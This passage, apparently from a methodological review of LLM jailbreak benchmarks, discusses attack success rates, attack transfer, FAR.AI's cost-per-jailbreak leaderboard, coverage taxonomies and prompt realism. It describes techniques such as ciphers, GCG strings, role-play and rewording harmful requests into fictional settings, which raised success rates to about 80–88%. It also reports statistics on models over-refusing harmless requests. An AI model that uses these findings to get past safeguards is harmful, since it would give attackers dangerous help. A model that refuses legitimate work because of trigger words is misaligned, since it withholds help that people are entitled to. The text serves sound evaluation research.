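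This result depends on how many prompts succeeded against both systems, as well as on the totals of 18 and 10. If only two had succeeded against both, the systems would have differed on 24 prompts, with 16 succeeding only against A and 8 only against B. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 15% of the time. The published ASRs would be the same in both cases, so testers should release the results for each prompt or do the paired comparison themselves. Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends reporting the differences between pairs of models along with their standard errors. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Wang showed in 2025 that a paired analysis can be several times more powerful than an unpaired one.

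Pairing can't correct a bias in the prompts, though. If somebody had developed all 100 prompts by trying them on A, the test would be unfair to A no matter how the tester analysed the results.

### Old attacks on new systems

This bias is the main objection to fixed collections of finished attacks. When an attack tailored to one model fails against another, the second model may be robust, or the prompt may have suited the first one better. To avoid penalising a model for its part in making the test, Maple and colleagues barred any model that had helped to create or tune the attacks, but they noticed after the run that they had missed one. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B had helped generate one attack and choose the settings for others, so the benchmark may exaggerate how much the attacks weakened it.

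Excluding these models is fairer to them, but the prompts may still be a poor fit for the remaining systems. Maple and colleagues sometimes couldn't reproduce the success rates in the papers that introduced the attacks. They suggest several reasons: the original models may have been more vulnerable than newer ones, the attacks may have been too specific to the original models, and the papers defined success differently.

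Xu and colleagues measured how well attacks carry over from one model to another. They built prompts against four source models, including Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek-V3, and sent them to three targets: Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.2 3B. The average success rate on the targets (transfer ASR) ranged from 3.73% for CipherChat, which communicates in cipher, to 43.42% for LLM-Adaptive, which searches for wording that makes the model begin its response with agreement. GPTFuzzer, which varies ready-made templates, averaged 52.24% when the researchers ran it directly against ten models, but only 7.84% when they transferred its prompts.

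That drop is an imperfect measure of how much the attack depended on its original model, because the source and target models also differ in how safe they are. Three techniques did better on average against the targets than against the sources. Xu and colleagues think this happens when the source model has stronger safeguards than the target. Running each attack from scratch against the same three targets would show how much less effective the frozen prompts are. Without that comparison, a transfer ASR of 4% might mean that the targets are robust, that the prompts don't suit them, or both.

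An adaptive attack avoids this problem because the attacker develops it against the system under test. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues broke twelve defences this way in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025). Their attack success rates were above 90% for most of the defences, although most were originally reported to have rates near zero.

### Putting a price on a jailbreak

FAR.AI's leaderboard instead measures how much an attacker would have to spend to find a jailbreak that works reliably, which can't be determined from an ASR. If each of 1,000 attacks works on a random 5% of requests, the ASR is 5% and none of them is reliable. If 50 of the attacks work on every request and the rest never work, the ASR is also 5%, but an attacker who tries them at random will find a reliable one after about twenty tries.

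Timm and colleagues collected 67 building blocks for attacks, such as personas, encodings and scripted follow-up messages, mostly from public sources. They adapted the ideas instead of copying the prompts, because they expected companies to have blocked the exact wording of well-known attacks. The blocks can be combined in more than 100 million ways. They drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced attacker designed another 500.

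They counted a combination as a "universal jailbreak" if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 requests in one of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. To save money, they first tried each combination on eight requests per area. Those that worked on at least half went on to 24 new requests, and those that again worked on at least half went on to all 72. The cost to an attacker is then roughly

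cost ≈ price per attempt × combinations tried × attempts per combination

In July 2026, the random search found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, at an average cost of $58 each, and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, at $278 each. It found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Using the rule of three, Timm and colleagues estimate that if such a jailbreak exists for either model, finding it this way would cost at least $14,200. They also estimated the costs for Grok and Gemini more carefully, by discounting near-duplicate attacks and assuming that the attacker stops after the first success. This gave $102 to $206 for Grok and $307 to $581 for Gemini in four of the five areas. In biology, the random search found no universal jailbreak for any of the four models.

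FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), calls the result "a floor, not a clean bill of health". The prices are for an attacker who has FAR.AI's tools and searches at random. The expert's 500 combinations produced 385 universal jailbreaks for Grok and 231 for Gemini, far more than the 1,000 random ones did. Timm and colleagues also left out attacks that change in response to the target, because these cost too much to run at this scale. The leaderboard therefore tests only static attacks, and a high price on it doesn't show that a model can withstand adaptive ones.

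### Why fixed collections are still worth running

Fixed prompts take little computation to use. Xu and colleagues counted the tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, that each technique used against Llama 3 8B. CodeAttacker, which puts the request into a fixed template, used about 900 tokens per request on average. PAIR, which keeps rewriting its prompt, used about 74,000, and LLM-Adaptive used 444,000. A tester who reuses finished prompts can skip the search for ones that work. This also saves time, and some testers told Axios for *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that they now get days instead of weeks to study a model before its release.

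Tests that use a large default collection are easy to repeat. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports results for 54 models on the same test of jailbreaks that seek help with chemical weapons. The chance that a single attempt would break the model was 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. Testing 54 models with equally skilled and persistent human attackers would be much harder.

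An old attack that still works is strong evidence of a problem, even though its failure would be only weak evidence of safety. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) found that a public jailbreak written for DeepSeek-V4-Pro's predecessor worked unchanged on the new model, so finding that weakness didn't require an adaptive attack. Static attacks can also show where a more skilled attacker would do well. For Grok and Gemini, FAR.AI's random combinations succeeded most often in nearly the same areas as the expert's, with a rank correlation of 0.93. That figure comes from only two models and five areas, and the expert used the same building blocks, so it may not hold for other kinds of attack.

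Fixed collections are especially good at catching regressions, where a new version of a system fails on something that the old version handled safely. FAR.AI ran the same attacks on Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5. The expert's combinations included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on the older version and none on the newer one, but in the other four areas the newer version was about as vulnerable or more so. A developer can rerun a fixed collection after every update and compare the results for individual prompts as well as the total. If an update fixes twelve failures and introduces twelve others, the ASR stays the same, but the results for each prompt show what broke. Even saturated prompts are worth keeping for this purpose, since a new version that complies with one has clearly got worse at something.

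## How is coverage of attack types assessed?

A collection can reveal failures only on the kinds of attack it contains, so anyone reading a score needs to know which kinds those are. Testers call this range of attack types the collection's coverage. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025), a paper on red teaming (attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses), describes the aim as a comprehensive view of the system's "harm surface". Nobody has a complete map of that surface, so testers compare a collection with an existing list of attack types, measure how varied its texts are, or try to estimate how much is missing.

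### Six dimensions

A collection can be broad in one respect and narrow in others:

- Subject of harm: what the attacker wants, such as help with fraud or weapons.
- Attack technique: role-play, a cipher or some other disguise.
- Language: English, Tamil and so on.
- Number of turns: whether the attack comes in one message or builds up over a conversation.
- Medium: text, images or sound.
- Route of delivery: whether the user types the attack or the system finds it in an email, web page or tool output.

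Ten subjects, ten techniques, five languages, one or several turns, three media and two routes make 6,000 combinations. MLCommons uses 24 prompts for each kind of harm. If a full test used that many for each combination, it would need 144,000 prompts. Testers therefore vary one or two dimensions and fix the rest. Maple and colleagues vary the subject and the technique, but every attack in the MLCommons test is a single text message from the user. A system that does well on it could still fail in a longer conversation, or when the attack arrives in an email.

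### Three ways to sort attacks

In *SoK*, Xu and colleagues sort 34 published attacks into seven classes by their main mechanism:

| Class | How the attack works | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Logprob-based | Searches for wording that works, guided by signals such as the probabilities a model gives to possible next words | 9 |
| Strategy-based | Uses a manipulative approach that people designed, such as persuasion | 8 |
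| LLM-based | Has another model write and refine the prompt | 6 |
| Multi-round | Steers the model gradually over a conversation | 5 |
| Flaw-based | Exploits a specific weakness, such as poor safety training in some languages | 3 |
| Shuffle-based | Makes small edits, such as reordering words or adding spaces | 2 |
| Template-based | Varies a set of ready-made prompts | 1 |

Xie and colleagues sort SORRY-Bench's 20 wording changes into writing style, persuasion, encoding and encryption, and languages other than English. Their grid of topics by wording changes describes what a prompt looks like, regardless of how the attacker produced it.

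Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026), in *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, sort attacks by what they achieve and which defence they get around. They used a model to extract attacks from 932 papers and arranged them into 507 types, including some they added themselves. They then placed each type in a grid. The four rows are the attacker's aims: harmful output, control of the system's tools, stolen information, and disruption of the service. The six columns are instruction tricks, persuasion, obfuscation (which gets past input filters), attacks through images or sound, indirect injection, and interference with the model's internals.

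The three schemes disagree about GCG, Zou and colleagues' method of computing near-gibberish strings.

| Attack | Xu and colleagues | Iyer and colleagues | SORRY-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG's gibberish string | Logprob-based | Obfuscation | No matching change |
| Request in a cipher | Flaw-based | Obfuscation | Encoding and encryption |
| Persuasion | Strategy-based | Persuasion | Persuasion |

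A collection of gibberish strings and ciphers therefore covers two of Xu and colleagues' classes but only one of Iyer and colleagues' columns. Xu and colleagues group attacks by how they work, which helps in estimating what an attacker needs. For example, GCG needs access to the model's internals, while a cipher needs only a chat window. Iyer and colleagues' columns are more useful for deciding which defence to fix.

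Xu and colleagues' classes are also hard to apply to finished prompts. The same role-play scene is LLM-based if a model wrote it and strategy-based if a person did, so a tester who has only the text can't classify it. The MLCommons scheme avoids some of this difficulty. It sorts attacks by how they bypass a model's safety controls when the model reads the prompt, and assigns each attack to exactly one mechanism.

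Even when people use the same scheme, they don't always agree on where an attack belongs. Iyer and colleagues had two people sort 115 attacks, and they chose the same cell 86.1% of the time. When a second model re-sorted 200 attacks, it chose the same row as the first model in 94.5% of cases but the same cell in only 80.5%, so most of the disagreement was about technique. Counting attack names would greatly overstate the number of attacks in the field, since GCG appears under 29 names in 376 papers.

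### Counting filled cells

The simplest measure of coverage is the share of cells in a grid that hold some minimum number of prompts. Suppose a grid has ten subjects and eight techniques. If 60 of the 80 cells contain at least one prompt but only 20 contain at least 30, coverage is 75% with a minimum of one prompt and 25% with a minimum of 30. One prompt is too few to estimate a cell's attack success rate (ASR). If a cell has 30 prompts and all of them fail, the rule of three gives a rough upper limit of about 10% for the true ASR.

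SORRY-Bench does very well by this measure. Its grid has 924 cells, counting the plain wording as another column, and each cell holds ten prompts. This covers wording thoroughly, but the wording changes add no new requests, so each topic has only ten distinct requests.

Measured coverage also depends on how finely attacks are classified. The MLCommons scheme has four families of attack, which it divides into eight categories and then 17 mechanisms. Maple and colleagues implemented twelve attacks, which covered every category but at most 12 of the 17 mechanisms (71%). They had to leave one attack, from the category "content framing and deception", out of the results because of a limitation in the judge, so a collection can contain a type of attack that its published score doesn't include.

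Iyer and colleagues used their grid to check three benchmarks. HarmBench's 18 attack methods fill four cells, all in the row for harmful output. The other two test agents, which are systems that can use tools and take actions. InjecAgent has 1,054 cases in which a tool's output contains a planted instruction, and AgentDojo has 629 cases in simulated working environments. Both fill the same two cells in the indirect injection column. Together the three fill six of the grid's 24 cells, or 25%. Two of HarmBench's cells are only partly covered, and excluding them lowers the figure to 17%. Adding AdvBench, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT fills no further cells.

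The same benchmarks cover about 80% of the grid if each cell is weighted by the number of attack types in it. Iyer and colleagues prefer the lower figure, because the number of types in a cell partly reflects what researchers like to study. That's fair, but the lower figure gives the same weight to disrupting a service through obfuscation, for which they list one type of attack, as to getting harmful output through obfuscation, for which they list 125. One of the six filled cells, stealing information by indirect injection, contains none of their 507 types. Neither percentage measures risk, so a list of the empty cells is more useful.

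A count of filled cells also ignores how evenly the prompts are spread. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) reports how many of six threat categories an automated attacker managed to activate, which doesn't show whether nearly all the successes came from one of them. The effective number of types does take this into account. If p_i is the share of prompts that belong to type i, then

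H = −Σ p_i × ln(p_i)

effective number of types = exp(H)

H is the entropy, a measure of how hard it is to guess the type of a randomly chosen prompt. If seven types are equally common, the effective number is 7. If one type makes up 70% of the collection and the other six make up 5% each, H is about 1.15 and the effective number is about 3.2, so the collection is about as varied as one with three equally common types. By the same formula, Xu and colleagues' seven classes, which contain 34 attacks, have an effective number of about 5.8. Iyer and colleagues' 507 attack types are divided much less evenly among four aims. Harmful output is the aim of 377 of them, so the effective number of aims is only about 2.3.

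The effective number depends heavily on how finely the scheme divides attacks. If the type with 70% of the prompts is role-play, and somebody splits it into seven kinds with 10% each, the effective number rises from 3.2 to 12.3, although the prompts are the same. Comparing two collections by this measure makes sense only if the same people sorted both with the same scheme.

### Measuring the variety of the texts

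Other measures compare the prompts directly, without a list of types. Self-BLEU measures how much each prompt's wording overlaps with that of the others. *PersonaTeaming* (2026), which uses model-generated personas to write attacks, calculates it from single words and reports diversity as 1 − self-BLEU. Self-BLEU takes little compute and catches copied text, but it misses paraphrases. "Write a fake doctor's note" and "Draft a forged medical certificate" share only the word "a", so they would score as very different prompts. One request translated into twenty languages would score as even more diverse.

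Embeddings help detect paraphrases. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. *AutoRed* (2025) defines diversity as 1 minus the average cosine similarity over pairs of texts, where a pair is either two generated prompts or a generated prompt and its starting text. With the second kind of pair, a generator that turned every starting text into the same new prompt could score well.

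The Vendi score keeps more information than an average does about how the similarities are arranged. To compute it, a tester makes a table of the similarity between every two of the n prompts, with 1s on the diagonal, and divides every entry by n. The eigenvalues of this table add up to 1 and show how much of the variation lies in each independent direction. The Vendi score is the exponential of their entropy, the same formula as the effective number of types but with eigenvalues in place of shares.

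For example, if ten prompts consist of two unrelated texts, each copied five times, the average similarity between pairs of prompts is 0.44 and the Vendi score is 2. If every pair instead has a similarity of 0.44, the average is the same but the Vendi score is 6, because no prompt is an exact copy of another. If all ten prompts were unrelated, the score would be 10.

The reliability of the Vendi score depends on the similarity measure used to compute it. Most embeddings respond strongly to subject matter, so ten copies of one role-play template containing ten different requests may be rated as varied, even though they test a single technique. Ten techniques applied to the same request may likewise be rated as similar. None of these text measures shows whether the attacks work, and self-BLEU would rate a collection of random words as very diverse.

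Timm and colleagues avoided the problem with subject matter by comparing the building blocks of their attacks. They ignored any blocks that all the attacks shared. The similarity of two attacks is then the number of blocks they have in common divided by the number of blocks used in either. If R is the table of similarities and each attack has a weight w, the effective number of attacks is

N_eff = (Σ w)² ÷ (wᵀRw)

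where wᵀRw adds up every pair's similarity multiplied by both weights. Two equally weighted attacks that share two of their four blocks have a similarity of 0.5 and count as 1.3 attacks. With equal weights, however, N_eff depends only on the average similarity, so it would be 2 for both sets of ten prompts in the example above. It also requires a record of how each attack was put together. FAR.AI had one because it assembled the attacks itself, but somebody copying prompts from a forum would have to work it out.

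### Estimating what is missing

A list of types can show which known attacks a collection lacks, but not how many attacks are missing from the list. Statisticians have a method for a similar problem in ecology, where a biologist wants to know how many animals belong to species that nobody has caught yet. The Good-Turing estimate is

chance that the next one is of an unseen type ≈ s ÷ n

where n is the size of the sample and s is the number of types that appear in it exactly once. Suppose a tester records 1,000 attacks and 40 techniques appear only once. The estimate is 4%, so about one in 25 further attacks should use a technique that isn't in the sample.

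If one of the 1,000 attacks is removed at random, there is a 4% chance that its technique appears nowhere in the other 999. The estimate works because the next new attack is in much the same position as the one removed. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability*, apply the estimate to software defects that users report and show that it is slightly too high on average. In a simulation with 20 equally common defects and 50 reports, the average estimate was 8.1% and the true figure was 7.7%.

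A single estimate can be much further off. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes an error bound that holds for any true mix of types. With 1,000 independent observations and 95% confidence, the bound is about 16 percentage points in either direction, so if the estimate is 4%, the true value could be as high as about 20%. The error will usually be smaller, but reducing the bound to two points would require about 64,000 attacks.

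The larger difficulty is that the sample has to be random. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas specify that the data must record real encounters, which rules out a curated list with one entry per defect. If a survey lists each technique once, every technique is a singleton and the estimate is 100%. SORRY-Bench has ten requests for every topic, so no topic appears only once and the estimate is zero. Neither estimate is evidence about attacks in the world, because the researchers decided how often each type would appear.

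A log of real attempts comes closer. *What Victims Take Away* (2026) analyses records from the game Tensor Trust, which contain 415,644 attacks by players on each other's accounts, 7.9% of them successful. Ignoring differences in capitals and spacing, the researchers counted 271,378 distinct attack texts, which they grouped into 121,226 families of variants. A Good-Turing estimate from this log would depend on whether a "type" means a text, a family or a broader technique. It would cover only attacks by people playing that game, and it would assume that attempts are independent, which is not true when players retry or copy an attack.

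The 40-in-1,000 example is therefore only an illustration. The closest established use is in fuzzing, where a program feeds software many automatically generated inputs to make it fail. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, treats fuzzing as species discovery, partly to estimate the risk that a vulnerability remains when testers have found none. An automated attacker that generates prompts at random could use the same approach, since it controls its own sampling. The estimate would describe what that attacker might still find, which may differ from what people would try.

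Capture-recapture is another method from ecology. Suppose two teams independently find 30 and 20 techniques, with 12 in common. The second team found 40% of the first team's techniques, so its 20 are probably about 40% of the total, which would be 50. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, cites a recent use of the method to estimate the completeness of a set of model-run security audits of web applications, and notes its best-known weakness, that the lists must be independent. If the second team had read the first team's report and found 18 of the same techniques, the estimate would drop to about 33. AdvBench, HarmBench and JailbreakBench share requests and authors, so applying this method to them would make the range of attacks look smaller than it is.

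### Differences within a category

All of these measures count a type as covered once the collection has enough examples of it. But examples with the same label can differ a great deal. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained a simple classifier to recognise malicious prompts from the internal activity of the model reading them, leaving out one dataset each time and testing on it. The classifier caught 90.8% of AdvBench and 42.8% of HarmBench when each was left out, although Fomin labels both datasets as harmful requests. A tester who had used only AdvBench to cover that category would have had no reason to expect the lower rate on HarmBench.

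Meta's guard model LlamaGuard caught 97.4% of the harmful requests in HarmBench and AdvBench combined, so it must have caught at least 94% of those in HarmBench. HarmBench therefore isn't simply harder to recognise. The gap between the two sets also depends on the classifier's design. When Fomin read the model's activity at a different position in the text, detection rose to 65.0% on HarmBench and 97.7% on AdvBench, still a gap of 33 points. A classifier built on a much larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, had roughly the same gap as the original.

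The most likely reason is that the two sets contain different kinds of text. AdvBench consists of short instructions, while the 400 HarmBench prompts Fomin used include that benchmark's contextual and copyright requests, which can look innocent. Fomin doesn't report results for these requests separately, so this explanation is a guess.

Detection rates also varied widely within other categories. Among indirect injections, the classifier caught 98.9% of InjecAgent but only 63% of BIPIA, a set with instructions hidden in emails, code and tables. Among jailbreaks, it caught 78.6% of WildJailbreak and 55.8% of a smaller multilingual set. The category averages were much closer together, at 71.1% for harmful requests, 70.8% for jailbreaks and 62.3% for indirect injections. In this experiment, a prompt's dataset was a better predictor of detection than its category.

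Variants of a single attack can differ as well. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) proposes two measures for this. The first is the variant sensitivity measure:

VSM = (best ASR − mean ASR) ÷ best ASR

The second, union coverage, is the share of requests on which at least one variant succeeds. Suppose a tester tries three versions of a role-play attack on 100 requests, and the versions succeed on 30, 20 and 10. The mean is 20%, so the VSM is 0.33. If no two versions succeed on the same request, union coverage is 60%. A collection that included only the weakest version would have an entry for role-play and an ASR of 10%, while an attacker with all three could get help with 60% of the requests.

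Covering a category therefore requires prompts from several independent sources, and preferably several versions of each attack. Testers can check the coverage by reporting results for each source separately. If the results differ as much as those for AdvBench and HarmBench did, the category is too broad to summarise with one number.

### Documented gaps

Gaps in language coverage are the easiest to measure. In figures that run to the end of 2024, Röttger and colleagues found that 113 of their 144 safety datasets, or 78.5%, were only in English. One dataset covered 106 languages, but by machine translation from English. The other 143 together covered 31 languages. Xie and colleagues found that models were inconsistent in refusing requests in languages with little training data, so translated datasets are still useful. But they can't include harms or ways of asking that are specific to speakers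 of those languages.

Attacks over several turns are also scarce. They account for five of the 34 in Xu and colleagues' survey, and the October 2026 version of the MLCommons benchmark excludes them, along with attacks that use images. They don't fit easily into a fixed collection, because the attacker's second message often depends on the system's first response. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) tests agents over several turns and in several languages, trying a series of strategies for each harmful goal. It reports a discovery curve, which shows the share of goals for which at least one strategy has worked so far. If the first strategy works for 20% of the goals and at least one of the first three works for 40%, a tester who tried only the first would miss half of the goals that can be achieved with the three.

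The gap for agents may have the most serious consequences. Iyer and colleagues found that attacks on a system's tools grew from 5% of newly published attacks in late 2023 to 16% in early 2026, but HarmBench doesn't test them. Results on ordinary harmful requests are a poor substitute. In Fomin's tests, LlamaGuard caught 97.4% of harmful requests but only 27.4% of indirect injections. Fomin couldn't test it on InjecAgent's tool-based attacks because LlamaGuard can't read tool descriptions. Its makers designed it to moderate conversations, but a buyer who saw only the 97.4% figure might use it to protect an agent.

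Some of Iyer and colleagues' cells are empty in all six benchmarks they checked. No benchmark tests whether an instruction hidden in a web page can make a model produce harmful content, as opposed to misusing its tools. None includes attacks that disrupt a service, though published attacks have made models generate 46 times as much text as normal or take 100 times as long to respond. An ordinary ASR wouldn't register these attacks even if a collection included them, because the content of the response may be harmless even when generating it is very expensive. A suitable test would have to measure the cost and time of each response.

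Iyer and colleagues call their result a lower bound on the gap in public testing, but it is an upper bound, because checking more benchmarks could only fill more cells. At least one public dataset outside their six seems to do so. Mosscap, which Fomin used, contains attempts to talk a model into revealing a password, and these belong in the row for stolen information. The empty row for service disruption is harder to dismiss, but six benchmarks are too few to show that nobody tests for it.

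Gaps in the lists themselves are the hardest to find. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), by Microsoft's AI red team, points out that benchmarks measure kinds of harm that are already defined. When models became more persuasive, for example, the team had to work out how people might misuse that ability before it could write any tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that a red team's findings also depend on its members and their instructions, and warns that finding no risks doesn't mean the risks are low. Iyer and colleagues tried to look beyond published attacks by adding 106 types that none of their papers mentioned, such as instructions hidden in calendar invitations, but the prompts for these types still have to be written.

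## Do the prompts resemble what real attackers write?

A collection can cover every known type of attack and still phrase its requests in ways that few attackers would. Golchin and Wetter think that AdvBench and HarmBench have this problem and that it makes models look much safer than they are. Their evidence is a count of common phrases and an experiment on ten models. Both work for Labelbox, a data-labelling company, which may benefit if people think the free collections are poor. But they publish their instructions and settings, so others can repeat the work.

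### Requests that incriminate the sender

Golchin and Wetter consider an attack realistic if it hides a harmful aim behind an innocent-looking request, is carefully designed to get past safety filters, and differs from everyday prompts.

Golchin and Wetter found the 40 most frequent words, two-word phrases and three-word phrases in AdvBench and HarmBench's standard requests. Many openly signal bad intent. "Steal" and "commit identity theft" suggest harm in any context, while "without getting caught" and "step-by-step instructions" become suspicious when paired with a harmful aim. Golchin and Wetter say that even attackers with minimal skill rarely write like this, because such wording triggers a model's safeguards.

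The count shows that these phrases are common in the collections, but not that they are rare among attackers, because it includes no attackers' texts. Golchin and Wetter say the collections fail the third criterion because so many of their prompts are near-duplicates, but near-duplication makes the prompts similar to each other, not to everyday prompts. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compared the two collections with 9,089 queries from a public log of chatbot conversations. On a similarity scale where higher means more alike, the collections' prompts scored 0.18 to 0.19 with each other and about 0.06 with the users' queries, so by that measure they meet the third criterion. Kaur adds that prompts can be far from ordinary use and still close to real attacks, and knows of no large public set of real attacks that could settle the question.

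### The rewording experiment

For the experiment, GPT-5.1 reworded the requests to remove the incriminating phrases while keeping the harmful aim. The rewording also moved requests from the real world to an invented setting. Golchin and Wetter then sent both versions to ten models, with these average results:

| Collection | Requests | ASR, original wording | ASR, reworded | Range across models, reworded |
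|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench, near-duplicates removed | 207 | 3.86% | 87.54% | 80–96% |
| HarmBench, standard requests | 200 | 10.55% | 79.10% | 71–89% |
| StrongREJECT, without AdvBench's requests | 288 | 3.54% | 88.06% | 74–97% |

The StrongREJECT result matters because Golchin and Wetter had developed the rewording on the other two collections.

Rewording also changed which models looked safest. On HarmBench's original requests, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash tied for the lowest attack success rate (ASR), at 0.5%, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 had an ASR of 8.5%. On the reworded requests, GPT-4o had the highest ASR of all ten models, at 89.0%, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 tied for the lowest, at 70.5%. With 200 requests, that 18.5-point gap is too large to attribute to chance.

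### Did the reworded requests ask for the same thing?

Golchin and Wetter conclude that models refuse mainly because of the phrases. *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations* (2026) states that such a conclusion is justified only if the edit preserves the information relevant to safety. If an employee who wants a fake doctor's note asks for "a template for a doctor's note", leaving out "fake" also removes the evidence of a harmful aim. Clinics need such templates too, so a model that provides one hasn't done anything wrong.

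Golchin and Wetter checked whether the reworded requests kept their original aim only indirectly, through the responses. GPT-4o summarized the harmful aim of each original request in a short statement. GPT-5.1, which had also done the rewording, then judged each response against that statement without seeing the reworded request. It rated how unsafe the response was and how practical it would be in the real world, each on a five-level scale. A response counted as a success if it reached at least the middle level on both scales, and one that missed the original aim was supposed to get a safer rating.

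This standard was easy to meet. The judge was told to consider whether fictional or abstract content could do harm if somebody adapted it, and the middle level for practicality includes ideas that are "not immediately operational". The second rating excluded almost nothing, lowering the AdvBench average only from 88.16% to 87.54%. The judge had different instructions for the original requests, with no practicality rating, but this probably made little difference because models refused most of those requests.

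Three human experts also rated 100 responses. The judge agreed with their majority on 90% for safety and 94% for practicality, while pairs of experts agreed with each other on only 82% and 77%. The judge's high agreement is weaker evidence of its accuracy than it appears, because most of the responses fell into one class. If 88 of the 100 were unsafe, a judge that labeled everything unsafe would agree with the experts 88% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's accuracy separately for each system and attack method, but Golchin and Wetter give only the totals.

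Still, errors of this size can't explain the jump. If half of the 100 responses were plain refusals on which everyone agreed, all ten disagreements about safety would fall among the other 50, for an error rate of 20%. Even if every error had raised the score, the ASR on the reworded AdvBench requests would be about 68%.

It is harder to tell whether a response about an invented setting is as dangerous as direct help, and the answer probably depends on the kind of harm. One response printed in the paper is a disinformation plan whose tactics match those of real campaigns, so the invented setting makes little difference. But a response about an invented computer system might leave out what an attacker would need for a real one. Under Anthropic's stricter contest rules in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a response succeeds only if it earns at least half the marks that a model without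 safeguards would get. Golchin and Wetter could have compared their responses with direct answers to the original requests in the same way.

The invented setting also makes it hard to tell what caused the rise. Fiction is itself an attack technique, and role-play and templates were among the most effective attacks in the MLCommons test. To separate the two causes, testers would need one version with the phrases removed and the setting unchanged, and another with the phrases kept and the setting changed. Golchin and Wetter tested neither version. Their results show that a low score on the original requests is weak evidence of how a model handles disguised ones. They do not show that the phrases caused most of the refusals.

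### Changing one word at a time

Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, came closer to isolating the effect of wording. They replaced only the most loaded word in a harmful request with a milder synonym. Refusals fell by 8 to 23 percentage points across eight small open models, but a classifier's harmfulness score for the responses rose by at most 0.04. Presumably, many of the responses that replaced refusals were still not much help to an attacker. The researchers couldn't make the substitution in about a quarter of the requests, because the loaded word had no synonym without a harmful association. They also relied on language models, not people, to check that the meaning stayed the same.

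When they deleted a whole phrase such as "without getting caught" from 23 harmful prompts, refusals fell by 17 to 36 points. As they point out, this changes the request, because the prompt no longer asks how to avoid getting caught. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) also found only a small effect of wording, with refusals of harmful requests falling from 66% to 59% without the trigger words.

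These effects are much smaller than Golchin and Wetter's rises of 69 to 85 points. The numbers aren't directly comparable, because the studies used different models and replacing one word is a smaller change than removing every suspicious phrase. But they make it likely that the invented setting accounts for a good part of the rise.

Models can be more likely to refuse harmless requests that contain words associated with attacks. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) analyses prompts from a competition in defending computer systems, where every request was legitimate. Models refused 30.5% of the prompts containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of equivalent prompts without them. Training can cause this. In an experiment in *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), researchers added refusals only to training examples that contained a particular word, such as "steal", and the model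 became less likely to answer harmless questions containing that word. Training a model to refuse bluntly worded harmful requests may therefore also make it refuse harmless requests that use the same words.

### What attackers and ordinary users type

AI companies' reports on the malicious users they have caught are probably the best public evidence of how attackers write. In the cyber cases described in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), most requests looked innocent, and the models consistently refused the openly malicious ones. After such refusals, one Russian-speaking malware developer asked for pieces of code that weren't malicious in themselves and probably assembled them elsewhere. The influence operators in OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) asked for help editing work reports and formatting data for worksheets.

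Requests like these would fail Golchin and Wetter's third criterion, because they look like everyday prompts. They are also hard to use in a collection, because editing a report is harmful only if the wrong person asks for the wrong reason, and a test of single prompts can't fairly count a helpful response as a failure. Chouldechova and colleagues found a related problem in a set of 160 supposedly harmful prompts from an earlier study. They judged that of its ten prompts about political activities, one clearly broke OpenAI's rules, seven were borderline and two were fine, so a high ASR on those ten is weak evidence about a model's safety.

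Other attackers make requests as blunt as those in AdvBench. Computer Weekly reports that a state-backed group asked Google's Gemini for code for a tool to knock websites offline, and gave up when Gemini refused. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports that a person linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister, and ChatGPT refused. Google describes an attacker who asked plainly, was refused, and then got help by claiming to be in a security contest, a story the attacker kept using for weeks. So it seems too strong to say that attackers rarely ask openly, though some rephrase the request after a refusal.

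These cases are a biased sample too. Companies can describe only the people they caught, and blunt requests may be easier to catch. Companies also choose which cases to publish, and cases in which the model refused make their products look good.

Chat logs include people nobody was investigating, but most of them aren't serious attackers. In *WildChat* (2024), a moderation tool labelled 88.51% of users' toxic messages as sexual, so a log like this contains relatively little about fraud or weapons. Many of its jailbreak prompts were exact copies of texts circulating online, so a collection of popular templates may represent these users quite well, even though it contains nothing new. *ToxicChat* (2023), which also draws on real conversations, notes that harmful content can be implicit in questions that seem friendly. The log that Kaur used is biased in another way, because its users had come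 to probe and compare models. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) points this out and adds that adversarial prompts tend to appear early in these users' sessions.

Community sites have a higher share of jailbreaks. *Do Anything Now* (2023) collected 15,140 prompts posted over the course of a year, of which 1,405 were jailbreaks. But people post what they think others will want to use, and an attacker with a working method has good reason to keep it private.

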